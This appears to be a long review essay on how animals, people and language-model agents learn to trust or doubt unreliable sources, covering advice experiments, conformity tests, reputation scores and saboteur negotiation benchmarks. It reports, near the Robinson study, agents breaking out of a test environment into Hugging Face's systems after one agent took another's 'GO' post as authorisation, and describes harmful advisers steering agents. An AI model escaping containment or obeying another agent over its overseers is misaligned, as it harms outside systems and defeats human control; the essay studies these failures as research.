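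Vassar College's *The Need to Deceive* quotes a warning from Flower and colleagues that changing alarms may eventually stop working, because victims could get used to every false alarm in a drongo's repertoire. Victims could also learn to doubt any alarm they hear while a drongo is watching them eat, as the capuchins seem to do when they compete for food.

### People who receive doubtful advice

In *Deception* (2005), the economist Uri Gneezy describes an experiment with two players, a sender and a listener. Only the sender knew how much money each of two options would pay them. The sender sent one of two messages, "Option A will earn you more money than option B" or the reverse, and the listener then chose an option. Gneezy varied the amounts, but option A always paid the listener more and option B always paid the sender more.

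| Option A pays sender / listener | Option B pays sender / listener | Senders who lied |
|---|---|---|
| $5 / $6 | $6 / $5 | 36% |
| $5 / $15 | $6 / $5 | 17% |
| $5 / $15 | $15 / $5 | 52% |

Senders lied less when a lie did more harm to the listener, and more when it earned them more. Listeners couldn't adjust to these differences because they never saw the payoffs. Overall, 78% of listeners followed the recommendation, which was sensible on average, since about 65% of the messages across the three versions were true. In the third version, however, only about half were true, so following the recommendation worked about as well as guessing.

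The other 22% of listeners chose the opposite of what the sender recommended. They may have inverted the message, or they may have ignored it and picked at random, which would lead them to the opposite option half the time. The result is consistent with 22% of listeners inverting the message, with 44% ignoring it, or with some of each. Each listener made only one choice, so the choices alone don't show which listeners inverted the message and which ignored it.

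In *Deception through Telling the Truth?!*, Matthias Sutter (2009) used similar games but also asked senders what they expected the listener to do. Their answers matter because a sender who expects the listener to do the opposite of what the message suggests can deceive by telling the truth.

| | Sender expects the listener to follow | Sender expects the listener to do the opposite |
|---|---|---|
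| True message | Honest advice | Truth meant to mislead |
| False message | Ordinary lie | Lie meant to help |

Sutter found that many senders told the truth in order to mislead. Counting only false messages would therefore underestimate how often senders tried to deceive. Sutter also ran the experiment with teams making the decisions, and found that they did the same.

These senders told the truth because they expected listeners to invert their messages, much as a sender in the food game becomes honest again in response to inversion. But their expectation doesn't show that listeners do invert, and acting on it can lose them money. If listeners follow 78% of messages, as Gneezy's did, a sender who tells the truth to mislead them will usually help them instead. In the third version of his game, that sender expects to earn about $7.20, compared with about $12.80 for lying.

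### How people learn what a message is worth

Most of these participants had no chance to learn from experience. In *Evolution of Communication with Partial Common Interest*, Blume, DeJong and colleagues (2001) had senders and listeners play repeatedly, in some conditions using symbols with no initial meaning. The players' interests agreed about some distinctions and conflicted about others. Symbols tended to acquire meanings for the distinctions that both sides wanted to communicate, while senders had reason to leave the others vague.

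This resembles the three-state game in which the sender reveals state 3 but uses the same message for states 1 and 2. A listener who learns that a symbol is vague is reading it correctly, so the listener is neither distrusting nor inverting it. New symbols also have no earlier meaning to invert.

Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested a version of Crawford and Sobel's game with several states and actions. Messages became less informative as the players' interests diverged, but senders still revealed more, and listeners relied on the messages more, than the theory predicted. If a listener knows that a sender exaggerates on a scale like this, the obvious correction is to choose a somewhat lower action than the sender recommends. Going to the opposite end of the scale would discard the information still in the message.

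In *Associative learning of social value*, Behrens, Hunt and colleagues (2008) gave people a better reason to invert advice. Participants repeatedly chose between two colours, one of which would earn a reward. Before each choice, they saw advice that they believed came from another participant, who might have reason to help or mislead them. The advice actually followed a schedule that made it mostly right in some periods and mostly wrong in others. Participants also had to learn which colour was currently rewarded more often.

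A learner in this task must decide how quickly to discard old estimates, the same trade-off involved in choosing a forgetting factor for a reputation score. Behrens and colleagues modelled participants as learners who estimate how quickly things are changing and so learn faster in unstable periods. The participants' choices reflected both the adviser's record and their own experience with the colours. Brain scans linked learning about the adviser and learning about the colours to neighbouring parts of the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain. People seem able to track an adviser's reliability separately from the question the advice is about.

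With only two colours, the best response to an adviser who is usually wrong is to invert the advice. The learning model does this once its estimate falls below one half. A good match between the model and people's choices is only indirect evidence that people inverted the advice, because someone who followed it in good periods and ignored it in bad ones would also match many of the model's rises and falls. Establishing inversion would require showing that participants chose the recommended colour less often in bad periods than they would have without advice.

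### Where the animal and human evidence differs

Both animals and people rely less on a source that has been wrong, but they differ in how often they could benefit from inverting its signals. An unreliable alarm rarely makes a predator less likely, so an animal usually gains nothing by treating it as evidence of safety. In Gneezy's and Behrens's tasks, rejecting one option means choosing the other, so even mild distrust can look like inversion. None of these experiments clearly shows listeners inverting a signal in a task with more than two options, but they may still be able to, since few of the tasks would have rewarded it.

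The animal studies reveal more about how doubt spreads. Gneezy's listeners met one sender once, and Behrens's participants judged one adviser on one kind of question, so neither experiment could show whether people would distrust the same sender on another topic or a different sender on the same topic. Among the animals, doubt depended on the caller and the meaning of the call in vervets, on the situation in capuchins, and on the caller's group in jays.

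Which of these patterns is best for a listener depends on why the sender was wrong. A caller who can't recognise leopards may still be good at spotting eagles, so listeners should doubt only her leopard alarms. If she lies to get food, they should trust all her alarms less when there is food to take. Listeners can learn little about a caller from even an honest neighbour's record, unless both have the same reason to lie. Listeners can seldom tell from a few false alarms which explanation is correct.

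Most of the experiments were also too short to include the sender's response. The magpies heard eight calls in about four minutes from a loudspeaker that could not adapt, and Behrens's adviser followed a schedule whatever the participants did. A listener could have inverted the messages from either source without the source changing them in response. The magpies adjusted within minutes, while the Lausanne robots took generations to discount the blue light because each robot's response stayed fixed for life. Learning within a lifetime should let senders and listeners adapt to each other much faster, but the drongos are the only senders here that biologists have observed changing their signals as their victims grew sceptical.

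These studies also don't show how long distrust lasts or how a sender can overcome it. Siberian jays still fled at once when they heard alarm calls from birds they had last lived with two to five years earlier. The magpies were tested only ten minutes after the false alarms, and by then they were again paying some attention to the unreliable caller.

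## How language-model agents treat unreliable partners

Agents built on large language models fall somewhere between magpies, which can learn within minutes to doubt a caller, and the teams of neural networks that faced a liar, which needed millions of steps of retraining. A language model's weights (the strengths of its connections) usually stay fixed after release, so in that respect it is a frozen listener. But its behaviour also depends on its context, the text it reads before each answer. If the context records that a partner has been wrong three times, the model can discount the fourth report without retraining.

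An agent's context can hold the developer's instructions, a history of the partner's reports, and notes that the agent or its colleagues made earlier. An agent that starts a new task without these has no memory of the partner. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measures trust by comparing an agent that remembers earlier games with a copy that forgets them, and counting how often each pays to verify a partner's work. If the agent with memory verifies a reliable partner much less often than its copy does, it has come to trust that partner. The copy serves as a baseline because models differ enormously in how cautious they are with new partners.

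### Noticing a failure and responding well to it

To judge whether an agent is too cautious or not cautious enough after a failure, one has to know the best response. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) built 324 scenarios in which they could calculate that response exactly. Each scenario has three decisions, such as whether to delegate a job, check a partner's work or help the partner improve. The prompt states how likely the partner is to succeed, how its ability may change, and what every action and failure costs. They worked through every possible sequence of actions and outcomes to find the choice with the lowest expected total cost at each point.

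In one scenario, an agent has three jobs, of types X, Y and X in that order. It can delegate each job to a partner at no charge or pay for a backup that always succeeds. The partner has a 70% chance of being good at X and an independent 70% chance of being good at Y. A good partner succeeds 90% of the time and a bad one 30%. A failure on the last job costs 12, and the backup for it costs 3.5. After the first job, a software change has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's ability at X, which makes the partner equally likely to be good or bad at it.

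If the partner succeeds at the first job, the chance that it is good at X rises from 0.70 to 0.875. The possibility of a software change lowers this to 0.725, which gives the last job a 73.5% chance of success. The agent should delegate that job, at an expected cost of 12 × 0.265 = 3.18. If the partner fails the first job, the chance of success on the last one drops to 51%. Delegating would then have an expected cost of 5.88, so the agent should buy the backup. The result of job Y does not change the estimate for X, so the agent should ignore it when deciding about the last job.

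Chu and Huang also wrote 36 pairs of histories to test this kind of judgement. The model reads one fixed history and makes one decision, then does the same with the other history in a fresh conversation. The best choice differs between the two histories in 31 pairs and is the same in five. In the table, a model reacts correctly to a pair if it changes its choice when the best choice changes and keeps it when the best choice stays the same, even if neither of its choices is the best one.

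| Model | Scenarios with all three decisions right | Pairs with a correct reaction | Pairs with both choices right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 36 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 36 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 36 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 33 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 36 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 35 | 30 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 32 | 29 |

Some low scores reflect badly formatted answers. A run ended as soon as the scoring program could not read an answer, which happened in at least 49 of Qwen's 141 imperfect runs and at least 41 of DeepSeek's 72. On the decisions it did reach, DeepSeek had the second-lowest average excess cost, after Sol.

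Sonnet reacted correctly to every pair but made the best choice in both halves of only 31. In one of the pairs it failed, a partner on a default contract has just had its work checked for quality. The agent should keep the default contract if the work passes and switch to a more expensive contract that rewards performance if it fails. Sonnet and Gemini chose the performance contract after a pass and an even more protective guaranteed contract after a fail. They adjusted in the right direction but bought too much protection both times. An experiment that measured only whether behaviour changed, as many of the animal experiments did, would have given them a perfect score.

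### What a check is worth

The value of a check, before counting its fee, is the amount by which it reduces the agent's expected later cost. A check has value only if at least one possible result would change what the agent does next.

In the delegation example, an agent that never saw the first result would buy the last backup for 3.5, because delegating would cost 3.94 on average. An agent that saw the result would delegate after a success and buy the backup after a failure, for an expected cost of 0.72 × 3.18 + 0.28 × 3.5 = 3.27. Seeing the result therefore saves about 0.23 on average. The agent gets this information free by delegating the first job, but if it had to buy it separately, any price below that saving would be worth paying.

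In another of Chu and Huang's scenarios, an archive team can test a junior source for 0.30. The test reduces later expected costs by only 0.046, so buying it raises the expected total cost from 10.009 to 10.262. Sol skipped the test, and the other six models bought it. After the source passed, Gemini made the best choice at both remaining steps, so an evaluation of only those steps would have missed the wasteful purchase.

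Several models often bought unnecessary tests. In 32 scenarios where skipping was best, Sonnet tested in 29, Gemini in 26, Haiku in 21 and Sol in none. In 17 of those scenarios, neither available test could have lowered later costs even if it had been free, yet Sonnet still tested in 15. Some models also skipped tests that were worth buying, including Haiku, which skipped eight of 42.

The waste in the archive example is only about 2.5% of the total cost. Habitually checking too much may also help in practice, because real partners can be less reliable than described. Chu and Huang state all the relevant probabilities in their prompts, so the extra checking can't help in their scenarios.

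Several models were worse at learning from ordinary work than from explicit checks. In a route-planning scenario, an agent can reserve two advisers' routes or rely on one adviser. Reserving both routes has a slightly lower immediate cost (1.837 compared with 1.860), but the agent learns from a success only that at least one route worked. Relying on one adviser shows the agent whether that adviser was right, which lowers the expected total cost from 9.282 to 8.681. Sonnet chose the option with the lower immediate cost in 14 of 15 such scenarios, and Haiku chose it in all 15.

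Seven of these scenarios had a counterpart in which the agent could buy the information as an audit. Sonnet bought the audit all seven times but never chose the informative option when it was part of the work. *Trust Between AI Agents* counts how often an agent pays to verify. This measure can show that the agent's trust has changed, but not whether it learns about partners efficiently.

### Giving models the right probabilities

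Some of these errors could come from misjudging the partner's reliability, and others from choosing badly despite a correct estimate. To separate the two, Chu and Huang repeated 24 scenarios and supplied the exact probabilities at every step, without recommending an action.

This helped less than one might expect. Across decisions with identical histories, GPT-6 Luna corrected four errors and made three new ones, while Haiku corrected six and made five new ones. Sol, which had been perfect on these scenarios, made one mistake. Qwen improved most, from 12 fully correct scenarios to 20, but six of its eight corrected decisions had been invalid answers rather than bad choices.

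Each scenario was run only once, so some of these changes may be due to chance. Even so, estimating reliability correctly clearly wasn't enough for most of the models. They also had to compare the downsides of the available actions and anticipate what each would reveal.

### Learning whom to trust from past answers

Often nobody can supply these probabilities, so a model has only its partners' past answers to rely on. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) studied how well models use such a record. They began with two peers, one always right and one always wrong. A small model saw their answers to five earlier questions, then a new question with both peers' answers. They trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to the new question.

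Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model had learned to trust the better peer, since the rise in accuracy alone didn't prove it. In their "Flip" test, they swapped the peers' roles in the final round, so that the peer with the good record was wrong and the other was right. A model that relied on the record should do much worse. Qwen 2.5-3B, which could read the peers' reasoning on the new question, fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% on a set of mathematics problems, so it had mostly judged the current answers and ignored the record. But its accuracy fell to 48.7% when both peers were wrong, which shows that it didn't judge the answers very independently.

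Zhou and colleagues then split the task into two steps. In the first, the model receives only the history and identifies the most trustworthy peer. In the second, it receives its own summary, the new question and the peers' current answers, and produces a final answer. Training rewards it separately for identifying the right peer and for answering correctly.

The method depends on hiding the current answers in the first step. When Zhou and colleagues gave both rewards to a model that saw everything at once, its accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 73.0% to 62.2% in the version where peers gave answers without reasoning. The model had learned a shortcut: it used clues in the current round to guess which peer was reliable.

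The main experiments used four peers, and in the hardest version three argued for wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen 3-4B and Qwen 3-8B, and used the two-step prompts on larger models without training them. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash scored 84.4% when it saw only the peers' current answers and 97.8% when it first named the most trustworthy peer.

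The history listed past answers without marking which were correct, so the model had to judge them itself. This is harder when the listener knows less, as the earlier formula for scoring a source against doubtful answers predicts. Qwen 3-8B identified the reliable peer 87% of the time on MMLU-Pro but 40% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash did so 92.5% of the time on GPQA.

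Zhou and colleagues repeated the Flip test with the two-step method. The table gives accuracy on GPQA when peers gave only their answers.

| Model | No peers | Trusted peer is right | Trusted peer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-8B | 52.5% | 50.0% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 82.5% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.5% | 85.0% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.0% | 97.5% | 35.0% |

The test set had only 40 questions, so each one counts for 2.5 percentage points and small differences could be chance. Gemini's fall is far too large to be chance. Zhou and colleagues regard such falls as a sign of success because they show the models now act on the record. But Gemini also gave up many correct answers it would have reached alone.

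A simple calculation suggests that Gemini relied too heavily on its peers' records. Suppose Gemini is right 90% of the time and a peer has been right five times out of five, which the beta formula turns into an estimated reliability of 6/7. If they disagree and their mistakes are independent, the odds are 0.9 × 1/7 to 0.1 × 6/7, or three to two, in favour of Gemini's answer. Gemini would have reason to defer only on questions where it was less sure than usual. An enemy that tells the truth in small rounds to lie in a large one would exploit this deference, and Zhou and colleagues warn that a trusted peer may later fail or become compromised.

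### Working out what a speaker wants

A listener with no record of a new partner's reliability may still know what the partner stands to gain. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models use this information. In one experiment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated how many more blue circles than yellow ones a noisy image contained, then saw another player's number. Both models shifted their estimates further towards that number when they had supposedly spied on the player's real answer than when the player had offered it as advice. They also shifted further when the players shared a reward than when the players competed.

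Another experiment varied both the speaker and the payment. Someone recommended a financial, property or medical option to the model or its user. The speaker might be a stranger or someone close, and might earn anything from nothing to $1,000 for the recommendation. Wu and colleagues compared the models' responses with a formula from psychology in which a speaker values an outcome at

λ × (listener's gain) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's gain)

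where λ is the speaker's benevolence, between 0 and 1. A rational listener works backwards from the recommendation to how good the option probably is. Wu and colleagues filled in the formula with each model's own ratings of trust and incentives, so they were testing whether its conclusions followed from its own premises. The correlation was 0.91 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was lower for models trained to reason at length, at 0.71 for o1 and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1.

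On 300 real sponsored adverts from YouTube, the correlation never exceeded 0.19 for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.3-70B. Adding a sentence asking the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised it to as much as 0.31. Models also followed the formula more closely on short transcripts than on long ones, which suggests that the other material distracted them. The adverts may account for some of the drop. Every channel had a sponsor, so motives probably varied less than in the invented cases, and less variation tends to lower a correlation.

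These models are old, and training can improve the skill even in a small one. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to find liars in a version of Avalon, a party game in which two of the five players secretly sabotage the group's missions. The training data included reasoning about what each suspect wanted the others to believe. On 25 new games, the best trained version outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and matched Claude Opus 5.5. Language models had written nearly all the dialogue in the dataset, so Qwen may partly have learned how those models write lies. In 20 games played by humans, the trained versions still did better than the untrained one.

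### Advisers who are wrong more often than chance

A source that is wrong more often than chance is the clearest candidate for inversion. In the available tests, language models follow such sources, and no test shows a model reliably inverting their signals.

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tests this directly. It gives a Gemma model and a Qwen model multiple-choice questions, along with a hint from a predictor whose reliability the prompt states. With four options, chance is 25%. If a hint is right with probability q and its errors fall evenly on the other three options, Bayes' rule says that it should change the log-odds of the suggested option (the natural logarithm of its odds) by

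ln(3q ÷ (1 − q))

This is zero at 25%, where the listener should ignore the hint. At 5% it is −1.85, so the listener should become much less likely to choose the suggested option. Both models became more likely to choose it, even when the prompt said the predictor was 25% or 0% reliable. They moved further towards the hint at a stated reliability of 1% than at 5%.

The models also underreacted to differences in reliability among the better sources. When reliability rises from 50% to 75%, the correct change in log-odds doubles from 1.10 to 2.20. One model's change rose only from 1.61 to 1.68, and the other's from 2.89 to 3.30. The hints were the same in every condition, so the experiment shows how the models respond to a description of a source but doesn't test whether they would learn from its mistakes.

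In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents a deliberately harmful adviser. Each agent had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, choose the best deal among online listings that included a scam, or pick the one code change that fixed a security flaw. The adviser, GPT-5, had the right answer and tried to steer the agent away from it. The agents were Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8.

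Without advice, these models solved between 67% and 74% of the tasks on average. The harmful adviser lowered their success by 40.6 percentage points, and a helpful one raised it by 19.9. Every model did much worse with the harmful adviser than with none, although a listener who understood that adviser could have ruled out whatever it recommended and done slightly better than without advice.

The models could tell good advice from bad. When Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate the advised action from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal), harmful advice averaged −0.47 and helpful advice 0.54. The request for a rating may have prompted an evaluation the models would otherwise have skipped. Either way, they resemble the models in Chu and Huang's benchmark, which often had the right evidence but acted on it badly.

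Robinson and colleagues relate their results to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent had reasoned that it should not harm outside systems. But when another agent posted "GO" on a shared message board and set a six-minute deadline, the first agent treated the post as authorisation and ran the code. It misjudged the other agent's authority as well as its reliability, because the other agent had no right to give the order.

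As a defence, Robinson and colleagues built a program that hides the advice from the part of the agent that chooses independently. The program uses separate queries to extract the recommended action, rate its value and work out what the agent would do without advice. It also keeps a trust score for the adviser, λ, which starts at 0.5. If the two actions differ, the program follows the adviser only when λ is greater than τ, the agent's expected success rate without advice.

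Like Mitchell and colleagues' message filter, this program can ignore an adviser but can't invert the advice. It also ignores a lot of good advice. With Robinson and colleagues' settings, a positive rating v on the first decision raises λ to 0.5 + 0.25v². If τ is 0.7, v must exceed 0.89 before the program follows the adviser, but helpful advice had an average rating of only 0.54. The program recovered 36.4 points under harmful advice but lost 17.2 under helpful advice, which was most of what the helpful adviser had added. A prompt warning that the advice might be manipulative recovered 18.1 points under harmful advice and lost 15.6 under helpful advice.

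Ignoring a source that is always wrong can be a mistake too. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gave nine models references that were wrong but close to the truth. When a model almost never found the answer alone, such a reference raised its rate of correct answers from 0.4% to 15.6%. But the same kind of reference could make a more capable model less accurate. How much weight to give a source therefore depends on the listener's ability as well as the source's reliability, and no rule based on reliability alone was best for any of the nine models.

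### Giving in to a wrong majority

Several peers can also mislead a model by agreeing with each other. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people sometimes went along with a group that unanimously gave an obviously wrong answer. Researchers now run similar tests on language models, with scripted peers.

Following a majority can be rational. Suppose a question has two possible answers and five peers, each right 60% of the time, all choose the same one. If their mistakes are independent, their agreement multiplies the odds of that answer by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which is enough to change the mind of a listener who was 85% sure of the other answer. If the peers are copies of one model that always make the same mistakes, their agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.5, the same as one peer's answer would.

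*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) measured how often 23 open-weight models abandoned a correct answer when all their peers agreed on a wrong one. The average was 22.8% on multiple-choice questions and 71.0% when models had to recall a fact without a list of options.

The paper also tested ways to make models more resistant to their peers' influence. The methods that reduced conformity to wrong peers also made models reject correct ones, much as Robinson and colleagues' defences discarded good advice along with bad. A model instructed to rely more on its own answer still needs further evidence, such as the peers' records or a way to check the answer, to determine which disagreements to resist.

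*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) varied how many of seven peers opposed the wrong answer. The table shows how often models adopted the wrong answer, with model size in billions of parameters.

| Model size | No allies | 1 ally | 2 allies | 3 allies | 4 allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 | 27.8% | 29.2% | 25.2% | 15.2% | 3.5% |
| 7 to 14 | 10.4% | 13.5% | 11.5% | 6.0% | 2.9% |
| 27 or more | 7.1% | 6.0% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

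A single ally is often enough to help a person resist group pressure. An ally made large models slightly more resistant but didn't help small or medium ones, which mostly gave up the wrong answer only as it lost its majority. They seem to count votes, so an attacker could sway them by adding agents to the group.

Larger groups don't always have more influence on a model. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), ten other participants often had no more effect than five. The similarity between the group's answer and the model's own mattered much more. All the frontier models tested gave in to answers that resembled their own, but they hardly moved towards distant ones. A few agents might therefore lead a model far from its original view through a series of small, plausible steps.

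An agent that yields to its peers may still retain its earlier view internally. *Silent Dissent* (2026) found that 8% of Qwen3.5-4B agents yielded, compared with 39% for Qwen3.6-27B and 90% for a Llama model. Readings of internal states still showed traces of the original premise in agents that had yielded. The traces were faintest in Llama, but this doesn't prove that Llama had abandoned the premise, because merely mentioning an alternative weakened the traces about as much.

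### Errors that survive in shared notes

An agent may also lose track of where an idea came from. *XYEval* (2026) gave agents misleading suggestions from users during tasks such as repairing software. In failed runs, agents tended to accept the suggestion almost at once, and some later described it as their own hypothesis. An agent that has made this mistake can't correct it just by learning that the user is unreliable, because it also needs to know which claims came from the user.

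The problem can spread when several agents write shared notes. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave each agent some of the facts about a medical case or a disaster. One agent received misleading evidence, and the shared notes contained false facts supporting the same wrong conclusion. They then checked whether the group could identify the misleading agent, ended with accurate notes, and answered the question correctly.

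One study tested GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and three Qwen3 models with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters. On average, groups answered 64.7% of the questions correctly but identified the misleading agent only 14.3% of the time and scored 43.1% on the accuracy of their notes. In one set of medical cases, GPT-5 answered 86.2% of questions correctly but scored 33.2% on the accuracy of its notes.

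Groups often reached the right answer because the question didn't depend on the false facts. In tests with GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash, unreliable facts appeared in 14% to 19% of the explanations for correct decisions and 61% to 72% of those for incorrect ones.

To see whether the remaining errors mattered, Wan and colleagues took 100 medical cases that a group had answered correctly despite false facts in its notes, and asked for a broader plan covering diagnosis, alternatives and treatment. In 43 cases, the plan was inconsistent with one based on accurate notes. Some of these inconsistencies may be ordinary variation, since two plans based on the same facts can also differ. Even so, a correct answer was poor evidence that the notes were safe to reuse. A reputation score that rewarded the group for its answer would also have rewarded whoever supplied the false facts.

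Wan and colleagues address this by checking claims before they become shared notes. Agents first compare their private evidence to find the misleading source. The system then breaks the existing notes into individual facts, keeps those that trusted sources support, and answers only from them. This improved all three scores for every model in every setting. For GPT-5 in the same medical cases, the rate of identifying the misleading agent rose from 10.9% to 55.6% and the accuracy of the notes from 33.2% to 78.7%, but the share of correct answers rose only from 86.2% to 88.9%.

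The order of these steps matters. When agents saw the shared notes before discussing their own evidence, accurate notes helped little and false ones did consistent harm. During checking, the system removes any shared fact that no trusted source supports, so it can delete a true fact that only a distrusted agent could have confirmed. Voting among neural networks has the same drawback.

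## Reputation scores and checks in networks of AI agents

Language-model agents often identify a partner as unreliable but still act on its reports. A developer can therefore leave the judging to a separate system that keeps scores, runs tests or holds deposits. Such systems matter most when agents send work to unfamiliar agents. For example, a planning agent that needs a summary of a contract might search a public registry and send the work to an agent that lists this skill.

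MCP and A2A, two standards through which agents offer their services, let an agent list a skill but have no field for how often the agent succeeds at it. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) argues that this omission drives out reliable agents.

### Why reliability stops paying

The economist George Akerlof described the underlying problem in 1970. If buyers can't tell good products from bad ones ("lemons"), they offer a price that reflects average quality. That price is too low for sellers of good products, so they leave the market, which lowers average quality and then the price.

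In Mittal's version, an agent is either reliable or unreliable, and it earns more if callers believe it is reliable. Advertising is free, so both kinds claim to be reliable and callers treat them all as average. An agent then has no reason to pay for better models and testing, because it earns the same either way. This is the babbling equilibrium again, but here the agents also get worse.

Mittal's remedy is to make false claims expensive. A caller can send an agent a task whose answer it already knows, or an independent evaluator can publish test results that others can reproduce. The gain from overclaiming is

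g = earnings of an agent that callers believe is reliable − earnings of one they believe is unreliable

The cost c is how much more an unreliable agent must spend than a reliable one to pass the tests. If the tests cost reliable agents nothing, an overclaimer's net gain is g − c, where g is the extra amount it earns when callers think it is reliable. Overclaiming is therefore profitable only when c is below g. Suppose agents earn 92 cents a job if callers think they are reliable and 55 cents otherwise, so g is 37 cents. An overclaimer that spends 30 cents a job on passing the tests comes out 7 cents ahead, but one that spends 40 cents loses 3 cents and would do better to advertise honestly. If the tests also cost reliable agents something, that cost must stay below g, or reliable agents won't take the tests either.

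Mittal simulated a market with reliabilities of 0.92 and 0.55. Without tests, reliability fell to 0.55 within a few rounds. With tests, overclaiming almost disappeared once c passed g. The simulation used no language models and shared the proof's assumptions, so it illustrates the argument but doesn't test it.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a test. Its buyers and sellers were all GPT-4o agents. A seller earned $4 from an honest high-quality product and $6 from a low-quality one advertised as high-quality, so the gain from lying, g, was $2. In one version of the market, sellers could back a claim with an $8 deposit, which they lost if a buyer successfully challenged it. If buyers challenge a share p of false claims, the expected penalty is $8 × p, which exceeds $2 once p is above a quarter. With deposits, fake sales fell from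 an average of 46 per run to 14, and both buyers and sellers earned more. When sellers received messages about a price war, the deposits made little difference to the number of fake sales.

Mittal's condition fits deliberate overclaiming better than the failure he considers typical, in which an agent wrongly believes it has an ability. The model assumes that agents know their own reliability. A mistaken agent would take the test expecting to pass, so the cost of cheating wouldn't deter it. The test can still expose it, but that depends on the test's accuracy, not on whether c exceeds g.

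### Errors along a chain of delegation

Hidden unreliability does more damage when agents delegate work they have themselves received. In Mittal's example, a planner asks agent A to extract the obligations from a contract, A asks B to summarise some clauses, and B asks C to resolve the cross-references. If each is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the final answer is right with probability

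0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.61

If a check catches and corrects half of each agent's errors, reliability rises to 92.5% for each step and 79% for the chain. Mittal's formula treats every caught error as corrected, which is optimistic.

The result also depends on whether the agents fail on the same contracts. The chain is right 85% of the time if they always do, but only 55% if they never do. Shared weaknesses are less harmful in a chain than in a vote, where they can produce a confident majority for a wrong answer.

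Chains also make it harder to score agents fairly. When the planner discovers a wrong answer in the independent case, each of the three agents has only a 39% chance of having erred. Lowering A's score because A delivered the answer would often penalize it for a mistake by B or C.

### Finding a saboteur without getting a deal

Even an accurate score helps only if agents use it well. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested this with a negotiation framework called TASMAN. Five language-model agents negotiated the terms of a project, such as its budget and location. A deal needed four of the five votes, and one agent had the secret goal of making every negotiation fail. Each game had at least one deal that all four honest agents could accept.

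After each of 20 games, every agent updated a private trust score for each of the others. The scores were its only memory of earlier games. Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of forming them:

- The model counted each partner's helpful and unhelpful acts, and the beta formula turned the counts into a score.
- The model followed a rubric of five measures, such as how often a partner cast a deciding vote against a deal.
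- The model chose its own criteria.

The next table shows how often honest agents scored the saboteur below every other partner in groups with two hard bargainers. Random ranking would put the saboteur last a quarter of the time.

| How agents formed scores | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Beta formula | 90–95% | 90–95% |
| Rubric | 74–77% | 96–97% |
| Own criteria | 98% | 75–89% |

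All three methods usually singled out the saboteur. The beta formula was never the best, but it was the only one that worked well for both models.

Yet agents that saw their scores without instructions for using them did not reach significantly more deals than agents with no scores. Sarker and colleagues then gave Grok agents the same scores with advice on how to use them in proposals and votes. The following results are for groups with one hard bargainer, where agents without scores reached a deal in 45.5% of games.

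| How agents formed scores | Deals with scores only | Deals with the same scores and advice |
|---|---|---|
| Beta formula | 35.5% | 66.0% |
| Rubric | 37.0% | 65.0% |
| Own criteria | 45.0% | 61.5% |

With the same advice but random scores, Grok reached a deal in 55.5% of games. This was not significantly better than with no scores, but it suggests the advice may account for some of the improvement.

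The voting rule explains why identifying the saboteur wasn't enough. A deal could pass with only one rejection, and the saboteur nearly always rejected it, so every honest agent's vote was decisive. Hard bargainers often rejected an acceptable deal in the hope of a better one, and the deal failed. They had usually identified the saboteur, but they recognised in only 0.8% of these cases that its rejection made their own vote decisive.

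The advice made Grok more willing to settle with partners it trusted. It didn't significantly help Gemini, which often disregarded its scores when casting a deciding vote. Some other models had little to gain from scores. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, reached a deal in 94.5% of games without them.

### Adding other agents' testimony

TASMAN's agents relied on their own observations. An agent that has just joined a network has made very few, so reports from other agents may help. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to combine direct experience with such reports, based on methods from wireless networks.

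Each agent keeps three beta ratings for every peer, covering the quality of its work, its honesty as a witness and its overall reputation. Higher ratings mean worse behaviour. A newcomer starts at 0.5, and agents stop sending work to a peer whose overall rating reaches 0.7.

When a peer delivers work, a language model checks it and records a pass or a fail. The agent can also ask witnesses for their own counts of the peer's good and bad work. It compares each witness's estimate with its own:

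gap = difference between the two estimates ÷ √(sum of their variances)

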